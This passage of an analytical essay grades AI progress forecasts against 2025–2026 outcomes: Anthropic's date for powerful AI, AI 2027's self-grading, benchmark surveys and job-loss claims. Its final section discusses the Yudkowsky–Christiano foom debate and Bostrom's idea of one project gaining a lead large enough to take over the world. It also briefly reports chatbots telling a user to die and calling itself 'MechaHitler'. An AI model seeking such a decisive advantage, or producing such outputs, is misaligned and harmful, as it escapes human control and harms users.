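| Elon Musk | 2025 | Digital superintelligence by end of 2026 ("for sure") | Almost due | Taylor |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI by January 2029 ("probably") | Open | Taylor |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2025 | 50% chance of AGI within three years | Open | Taylor |

Krishnan's phrase "effectively proven wrong" describes Musk's 2024 forecast better than it describes any forecast in the table of safety advocates. Marcus blamed Altman himself for the hype about GPT-5, but Bouchard used Amodei's forecast about code to warn effective altruists.

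It is partly fair to hold Amodei's mistakes against safety advocates. They can't treat him as one of their own only when he warns about catastrophe and not when he is wrong about code, and Anthropic sent its date for powerful AI to the White House as policy advice. But Zvi doubted the code forecast from the start, and other advocates openly doubted Anthropic's date.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

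As far as Greenblatt knows, Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date for AGI. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had given a wider range a little earlier, writing that such systems would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)", a line quoted in *Broad Timelines*. At the end of August 2025, after GPT-5, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said only that things were "pretty well on track".

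Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. Amodei imagined millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He reasoned that the predicted AI should be able to automate nearly all of the work in three areas: AI research, the scientific research that people at a typical company can do remotely, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as false. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, since "we expect" suggests a higher one and "pretty well on track" a lower one.

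Waiting until mid-2027 does little to help people prepare, so he also worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. He compressed the remaining events in the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of the time and got this schedule.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a day |
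| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does all, or virtually all, research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does all, or virtually all, AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt thought there was only about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, mainly because that date was far ahead of the trends. METR's trend implied that at the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks, which he thought were easier than real work inside an AI company. He considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI might speed up AI research, but the speed-up would have to be enormous and come very soon. The time horizon might start doubling faster and faster, but nearly all of that acceleration would have to come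 within the next two doublings. A breakthrough might also break the trend, but he thought ones that large came about once a decade in AI software engineering.

He had more sympathy for a simpler argument. A year and a half earlier, AI could hardly do software engineering by itself, and now it was fairly good at it, so another year and a half might be enough to automate the job.

Events in 2026 have fallen between the two. Wiblin says that by July the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt's rule of thumb was to halve METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering work, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or about a working day. That matches the schedule's figure for March 2026 and is far short of the two weeks it gives for June. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up, well below the fourfold one that Anthropic's staff reported.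 His estimate also falls between the schedule's figures for March and June.

Greenblatt also underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to roughly double engineers' speed and complete most day-long tasks by early 2027, and both seem to have happened at least six months sooner. His 6% now looks a little low. But the schedule calls for AI to do virtually all research engineering this month, and even the AI Futures Project's much-shortened November forecasts don't predict that this early. Anthropic's date will probably be too early, but by less than most people thought in 2025.

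### Mass job loss

In August 2025, David Sacks wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" were overhyped. The most prominent recent prediction of that kind was Amodei's. In May, Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios added that the change would come gradually and then suddenly, "perhaps next year", which is earlier than most of Amodei's range.

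Some safety advocates made similar claims. Krueger said that the AI he expected in about five years would "at best" cause near-total unemployment. Hinton said in December 2025 that AI would be able to replace "many, many jobs" in 2026, according to Fortune. His forecast is about what AI can do, and employers may take years to use that ability. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now admits that he was wrong by about a factor of three, as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports.

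Some people who predicted mass job loss were not doomers. Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, said that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. Zvi, a well-known safety advocate, called this "Obvious Nonsense" unless superintelligence arrives first, because companies don't adopt technology that fast. Sacks has nevertheless used "doomer cult" for people who want AI regulated and fear widespread job losses.

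The employment figures so far support Sacks. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. But he found that companies had become slower to hire young people for the most exposed jobs, and Amodei had worried most about entry-level workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

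Unemployment was even lower in November, at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in December 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from the same month, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have on the earlier trend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and a layoff count misses the young people they never hired. But neither suggests unemployment near 10%.

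Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed yet. It is also hard to grade, because he said only that the outcome "could" happen. Another forecaster, Guive Assadi, put the chance of six months of unemployment above 10% within five years at less than 30%, and Amodei could agree with that estimate without contradicting his own forecast.

Amodei's emphasis has kept changing. By Lichtenberg's account, he wrote in January 2026 that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. In June he was again warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". An economist could hold both views by expecting higher productivity for a few years and lasting job loss later, but nobody can test that prediction unless Amodei says when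 he expects the change.

### Why collected predictions look so bold

Most of the short quotations above come from collections, which over-represent bold forecasts. Taylor acknowledges this bias in her own list, which she calls a convenience sample. She prefers specific near-term predictions because she can grade them sooner, and she notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect more from AI.

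She graded 12 forecasts about 2025. She marked one right, Marcus's prediction that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks that year. She marked another partly right and the other ten false or probably false, nine of them because the forecasters had expected too much. People rarely post forecasts that AI will improve at the usual rate, and others rarely copy them down, so her results don't show that three-quarters of all forecasters expected too much of 2025.

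A list can be badly distorted if its collector notices bold forecasts more often than cautious ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 forecasters are bold, and that the collector notices half of the bold forecasts but only one in twenty of the rest. The list will then have 5 bold forecasts and 4 or 5 cautious ones, so about half of it will express a view held by a tenth of the forecasters. Taylor lists 73 forecasts from 2025 for later years and files 53 of them under 2030 or earlier, though some of those are from sceptics predicting that little will happen.

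Not all of the bold forecasts were wrong. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and according to Wiblin's account of METR's results, they could, at least in software.

Surveys that put the same questions to everyone avoid this kind of selection. One survey of 421 people did this for 2025. In an older and larger one, from October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do any human task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. So ordinary researchers, on average, thought there was a real possibility of something like AGI by the date for which critics mocked *AI 2027*. But survey answers can depend heavily on wording. When the same survey asked about machines doing any human occupation, which should mean much the same thing, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116.

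80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and finds that all five had moved their AGI dates earlier in recent years. It says that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that none of the groups is especially reliable.

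## What was expected of AI in 2025, and how fast it has moved since

Most of the dates forecast for AGI are still in the future, but the forecasts of what AI would do in 2025 can now be checked. AI advanced more slowly that year than it does in *AI 2027*, the most aggressive of the well-known scenarios, but about as fast as the typical respondent to a survey of 421 forecasters had expected. Most of those forecasters were worried about AI. In 2026, AI advanced faster than almost everyone had forecast.

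### The stumbling agents of mid-2025

*AI 2027* begins with a chapter called "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using a web browser or editing files. In the chapter, companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses, but few people use them. Out of public view, more specialised agents are starting to change how programmers and researchers work. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the agents as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". People on Twitter swap stories about tasks the agents have bungled. The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, yet many companies find a use for them.

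Most of this matches the summer of 2025. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia, but the product struggled to find users. Coding agents did much better. By early September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year at its current rate, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The authors thought they had made only small errors here. People didn't give agents many instructions through Slack or Teams, although the chapter had predicted they would, and coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than the authors expected.

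AI systems were still unreliable. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) found, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, that they could write working code that nobody could easily use because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

For August 2025, the critics' favourite text, AI 2027, forecast clumsy, expensive assistants that programmers liked and most other people ignored. A disappointing chatbot launch does not contradict that. But the authors don't deserve much credit for the forecast, since they were writing only a few months ahead. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an outside check published that July, complained that a public tracker was giving the scenario "100% accuracy" for statements that were obvious, such as that better agents cost more, or already true when published.

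### Two scores that anyone could check

The chapter's footnotes contain two forecasts that are harder to get right by luck. One was that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The test has 500 real problems from Python software projects, and a program checks the answers. The best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The starting score was 72%, so the forecast implied a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that. The best score at the end of the year was still only 81%.

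The forecast was reasonable, but it clearly missed. A commenter on the July check worked out that successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had gone from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025, or about 3.5 points a month. Another three months at that rate would have taken the score to about 83%. Epoch AI still finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped where they did. It estimates that only 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and models have together solved 87% of all the problems.

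Scores on the test also depend on how a company runs it. Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with one attempt at each problem and 80.2% when Anthropic used more computing power on parallel attempts. Different set-ups presumably explain why OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 when Obsolete gave it 65%. The forecasters could have counted the 80.2% and called the scenario's forecast a near miss, but they didn't.

*AI 2027*'s other forecast was for OSWorld, which tests whether AI can do simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%, and a typical person scores about 70%. *AI 2027* predicted 65% by mid-2025. In mid-July the best score was 45%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* suggested that both targets might take twice as long as the scenario allowed, and that stretching the whole timeline to match would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. One of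 the scenario's co-authors mostly agreed with the post, but said "mid-2025" was supposed to mean the end of August, which the scenario had never made clear.

OSWorld scores then rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the forecast remarkably accurate because it missed by only about a month. That is a bit generous, since the forecast covered only five months and a month's delay means progress ran at about five-sixths of the expected speed. Epoch AI notes that a major update in July changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so scores from before and after it aren't strictly comparable.

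A critic who had looked up these two numbers when GPT-5 came out would have found AI well behind on both. That would have been a better argument than any in Sacks's post, even though one of the gaps closed within two months.

### Research help by the end of 2025

In the scenario's next chapter, a fictional company called OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, the research helper that Marcus had doubted anyone could build by late 2025. In its grading, the AI Futures Project says real AI was by then helping a good deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research. It adds that it had never predicted AI would be great at every part of that research.

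A reader of the grading asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when nothing like it existed. The reader pointed to a graph from April 2025 on which Agent-1 would need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. At the end of 2025, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours and 49 minutes, at the easier 50% standard. The authors have since found a mistake in a graph they shared that spring, which may have made Agent-1 look too strong. Even so, Marcus was closer to the truth about research agents than the scenario was.

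The line Ernest Davis picked out, about "PhD-level knowledge of every field", comes from the same chapter. In context, it explains why Agent-1 could help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI Futures Project judged it on track on that point because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had moved to stricter safeguards. A reader replied that these were precautions, and that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for them. Neither step shows whether the models knew every field as well as someone with a PhD, so the grading doesn't answer Davis's challenge.

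One of the authors' forecasts may have been too optimistic. They wrote that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this only as a potential counterexample, because the forecast excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour.

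### How the authors graded themselves

The February 2026 grading covered predictions up to the end of 2025 and gave each numerical prediction an estimated "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means AI advanced as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. SWE-bench shows roughly how this works. If the scenario's scores had risen in a straight line from 72% to 85% over five months, they would have passed 74.5% after about one month. Actual scores took five months to reach 74.5%, a pace of about 0.2.

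Other predictions did much better. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June as predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though the authors guessed that nobody had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph they had shared online. Readers in April 2025 had seen that graph, so they could fairly use the lower figure.

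The authors' overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. They preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

To see why, suppose that all 7 computing predictions are exactly on pace, and that the other 8, split evenly among four categories, are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%. The authors thought that how much computing power companies buy is less informative than what AI can do with it, so they averaged over categories, which gave computing less weight. That method also happened to make their own scenario look worse.

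The lowest score was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, where the pace was 17%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario's takeoff depends on it, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that AI's help with research had grown over the year about as much as he had expected, but from a lower starting point. He and his co-authors wrote the scenario before METR published its trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and they had overestimated how much AI was already helping.

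Kokotajlo's reply makes the 17% less alarming, but the error remains. By the end of 2025, AI was helping with research about as much as the authors had assumed it was in April, which puts it some eight or nine months behind. If its help keeps growing at the expected rate, that lag will stay the same, a much smaller error for the forecast than if progress were moving at a sixth of the expected speed. Nobody can directly observe how much AI helps with research, so both the original forecast and its grade rest largely on the authors' judgement.

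### The schedule at a slower pace

*AI 2027*, published at the start of April 2025, has the takeoff begin in January 2027 and finish by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027, and finish after about 51 months, in mid-2029.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
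| 100% | The scenario | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August 2026 range | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 84% | February 2026, median of single predictions | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 75% | February 2026, mean of single predictions; also the central figure in August | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | February 2026, the authors' overall figure | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 58% | February 2026, lowest average over categories | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

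The choice of average therefore moves the end of the takeoff by a year and a half. The authors also expected companies to add computing power and researchers more slowly in later years. With that adjustment and the 65% pace, they projected a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Stretching the timetable like this assumes, without much reason, that whatever slowed AI down in 2025 will slow the takeoff by the same proportion. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that up to 2026 they had mostly extended straight lines, and that from 2027 the effects of AI on its own development made everything much harder to predict. They thought the changes they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Twelve months of change could then take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, a far wider range than anything in the table.

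A commenter on Second Thoughts made a related objection, that *AI 2027* tells two stories and getting the first one right doesn't make the second one true. In the first, AI gets steadily better until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most office work. Second Thoughts itself argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier won't disagree much about events until very capable AI exists. Lifland thought there would be evidence before then, but worried that it wouldn't be obvious enough to change many minds.

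The second grading, in August 2026, put the pace at 70–90%, with a central figure of 75%. AI had probably sped up, but the AI Futures Project had also changed what it was grading. It dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, and its computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. Dropping the benchmark predictions would raise the average and dropping the computing predictions would probably lower it, so one can't attribute the whole rise from 65% to acceleration.

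The authors also reported their failures in 2026. The scenario has China's leaders nationalise AI research in the middle of that year and start pooling the country's computing power, and nothing like that seems to have happened. Their biggest numerical error was in how many Americans would see AI as an important issue. Public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so they could have left this out of an estimate of AI's speed, which would then have been higher.

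In 2025, AI was behind *AI 2027* on every average the authors tried, and critics who thought the scenario too fast were right about its opening stretch. The authors were grading their own forecasts and could have been lenient about what counted as a hit or which predictions to drop, but they published their spreadsheet and chose a stricter average than they had to. The two outside checks also leave little doubt about 2025, since both found AI late on the tests they looked at. Still, the scenario goes from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years, and progress at two-thirds of that speed is not a plateau. By November 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic had led the authors to put reality about five months ahead of the scenario on one measure.

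### A longer test from 2021

Kokotajlo posted an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so its predictions can be checked over five years instead of a few months. Collier (2026) went through it with him line by line in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called it "frighteningly accurate".

He had predicted that excitement about chatbots would build through 2023, and that by then companies would be spending over $100 million to train a model and earning it back. He also predicted a fight between the United States and China over chips, which began in 2022, two years earlier than he expected. He described models that write "notes to self" before answering, now a standard technique called chain of thought. For 2026, he predicted useful AI assistants and hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and there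 are now over a billion.

His entry for 2025 is the most relevant to the argument about GPT-5. "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", he wrote. Instead, companies would have models work longer before answering, and in organised groups. OpenAI did much the same four years later, when it spent less on pretraining GPT-5 and relied more on training it to reason. The best-known doomer forecaster had therefore predicted the end of ever-bigger models, which critics took as a sign that the doomers' forecasts had failed.

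Kokotajlo also got a lot wrong. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship that would split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology. He told Collier that he was basically wrong about this, although nobody has good data on how much propaganda there is. He thought the chip shortage would ease by 2024, but it got worse, and he overestimated how quickly companies could build new chip factories. He also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web-research problems.

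The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how the technology develops, but weaker evidence that he can predict dates, since he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". It is also famous largely because so much of it came true, so some of its success is probably the luck of one forecaster among many whose story happened to fit. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the essay should make her trust *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario covers fewer years but many more changes in the technology.

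### What 421 forecasters expected

Neither of Kokotajlo's scenarios shows what safety-minded people in general expected of 2025. The best evidence of that is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain that they wanted forecasts on record because people were then arguing about whether AI had hit a wall. Dean and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*. After the data were filtered, the survey had 421 respondents.

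Most of these respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be human-level AI, which the survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, so critics would have called most of them doomers.

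The forecasts in this table are medians, and the starting values are those that the survey gave its respondents.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
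| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at a yearly rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench, as *AI 2027* did, and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 72% on SWE-bench. This made forecasting easier for later respondents. Some respondents who explained their low Cybench forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

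Respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well on the five tests. The 80% ranges they gave should have contained the true value about 80% of the time, and they did so between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the test. For revenue, the ranges contained the true value only 58% of the time.

The big mistake was on revenue, where the forecasts were far too low. Part of the error came from the starting value, which was an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the companies were earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion at most, and it grew nearly fivefold. Because customers were paying for the models of 2025, this growth is evidence against the view that they scored well on tests but weren't much use to anyone. Second Thoughts, looking at even higher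 revenue in 2026, makes a more careful criticism, that revenue is enormous for such a young technology but still small for AI as capable as the test scores imply.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would rise, and both did.

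Ajeya Cotra reviewed her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She came third of the 421 participants, despite being too optimistic about nearly every test and predicting too little revenue, at $17 billion. People usually accuse forecasters like her of the opposite mistakes, underrating progress on tests and overrating how useful AI will be.

The respondents chose to take part, and most of them came through one website's newsletter and posts, so their forecasts don't show what AI researchers or the public expected. They are close to the right group, though, for a dispute about what the doomers had predicted. The bigger worry is that people who volunteer to put numbers on a form may be more careful than those who write alarming posts. A median also hides extreme forecasts. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest score theoretically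 possible.

Accurately predicting next year's test results also doesn't show that someone is right about AGI. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the five test results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be due to chance, so the results don't support either group's dates.

The survey results show that AI progress in 2025 at least matched what most safety-minded forecasters had expected. Some individuals, including Greenblatt, had expected more, and the typical respondent overestimated the score on one of the five tests. But the group did not overestimate test scores overall, and it greatly underestimated revenue. It most clearly overestimated how worried other Americans would be.

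### Forecasts for 2026

Many forecasters then underestimated AI progress in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions from several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but a reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress quite well.

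| What they were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
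| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion a year | About $65 billion a year (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

In March 2025, Todd wrote that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company hype. That August he joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel, where he made his three forecasts in the table and was more bullish than most other members. Yet he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to reach their September 2026 level until 2030. On the hard programming test, the panel's median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and only 33% for 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

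He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. He also hadn't appreciated how scores rise on a new test. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that goes from 2% to 4% will later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%. Scores can therefore stay very low for a long time and then rise quickly.

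Todd's scores seem to contradict Taylor's list, on which most forecasts for 2025 had expected too much. But her list over-represents bold forecasts, and those about 2025 were likely to be too early. Most of the forecasts Todd scored come from panels that asked everyone the same questions, and the typical panel member expected progress too late. His set also runs well into 2026, when progress was faster.

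Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on its authors' own estimate that AI has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. He compared revenue himself and found that it had exceeded the most aggressive scenario. He also found that most forecasters, including himself, had rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, though Todd says formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.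 Cotra had been about 80% sure that AI would not be able to write a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science from scratch by the end of 2026. Her mid-year check, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), already listed more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled, with proof checkers confirming the results.

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that, by decades if he shared the researchers' dates. But his more general argument in spring 2025 was that AI would improve fastest where a program can check the answers, and mathematics is the clearest case. The breakthroughs of 2026 show that AI had not stalled in August 2025. They are weaker evidence of how soon it will master work that is harder to check.

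## Whether one company was expected to pull ahead by 2025

David Sacks's main charge was that the doomers had wrongly expected one self-improving model to leave its rivals behind, and AI's progress in 2026 doesn't settle whether he was right. Some safety advocates did expect one AI to pull far ahead of the rest eventually, but the best-known of them gave no date, and *AI 2027* predicted it for 2027. That scenario also forecast a wider lead for late 2025 than any company turned out to have, so Sacks was right on that narrower point.

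### Yudkowsky, Hanson and "foom"

The view Sacks attacked is mostly Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later reprinted the exchange. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent many things over decades. Yudkowsky thought that human-like AI would soon become vastly superintelligent through extra computing power and self-improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought this could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts the clock. In his view, if anyone controlled what happened next, it would be whoever had the first such AI.

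An economist writing for Econlib sided with Hanson and expected any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, with no great advantage for whoever came first. Sacks reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on a threshold, which he compares to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Likewise, an AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself would eventually stop, while a slightly better one would continue. Two companies just short of the threshold could look evenly matched until one of them crossed it.

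A close race in 2025 is roughly what Yudkowsky's theory would predict if nobody had reached the threshold yet. Sacks's evidence therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it also gives it little support. When Paul Christiano debated Yudkowsky in 2021, he complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out.

Yudkowsky did not commit himself to 2025 either. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) transcript, Christiano asked him whether he would be surprised if, in ten years, AI was a pretty big deal but there was still "no crazy AGI". Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". He mentioned 2025 in a hypothetical meant to test Christiano's theory, asking whether Christiano's forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055", but he gave no odds on either date.

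Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the prediction more conditional. Bostrom wrote that whether any project gets a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it take over the world, depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. A project that is months ahead will finish before anyone else starts if the takeoff lasts days, but several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts decades. He didn't say when the takeoff would begin.

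### Advocates who expected a close race

Christiano also fears that people will lose control of superintelligence, yet he expected something much more like what Sacks saw. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This takeoff is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's. Doubling output in four years would take growth of 19% a year, up from just under 3% now, which doubles output in about 25 years.

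He gave two reasons to doubt that one project would leap ahead. First, if an AI could transform itself in a day, an earlier, weaker one could probably have transformed itself in a month, and would have done so first. Second, big leaps mostly happen in neglected fields. He thought DeepMind's Go-playing programs had jumped ahead because a large laboratory was competing with what individual programmers had built. Once companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, he said, "it is hard to pull ahead (though could still happen)".

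Christiano was not certain of this. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that lots of people in the AI safety community had "strongly opposing views". Readers of the 2021 debate seem to have moved towards Yudkowsky. In one informal survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), the median answer went from 5 to 7. Forecasters on Metaculus still gave Christiano's version 69%, down about four points. Sacks was therefore describing a view that many doomers held, though one of its leading opponents was also a doomer.

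Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually settled on a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. The early date favors Yudkowsky's view, but the near-tie between the companies looks more like what Christiano expected.

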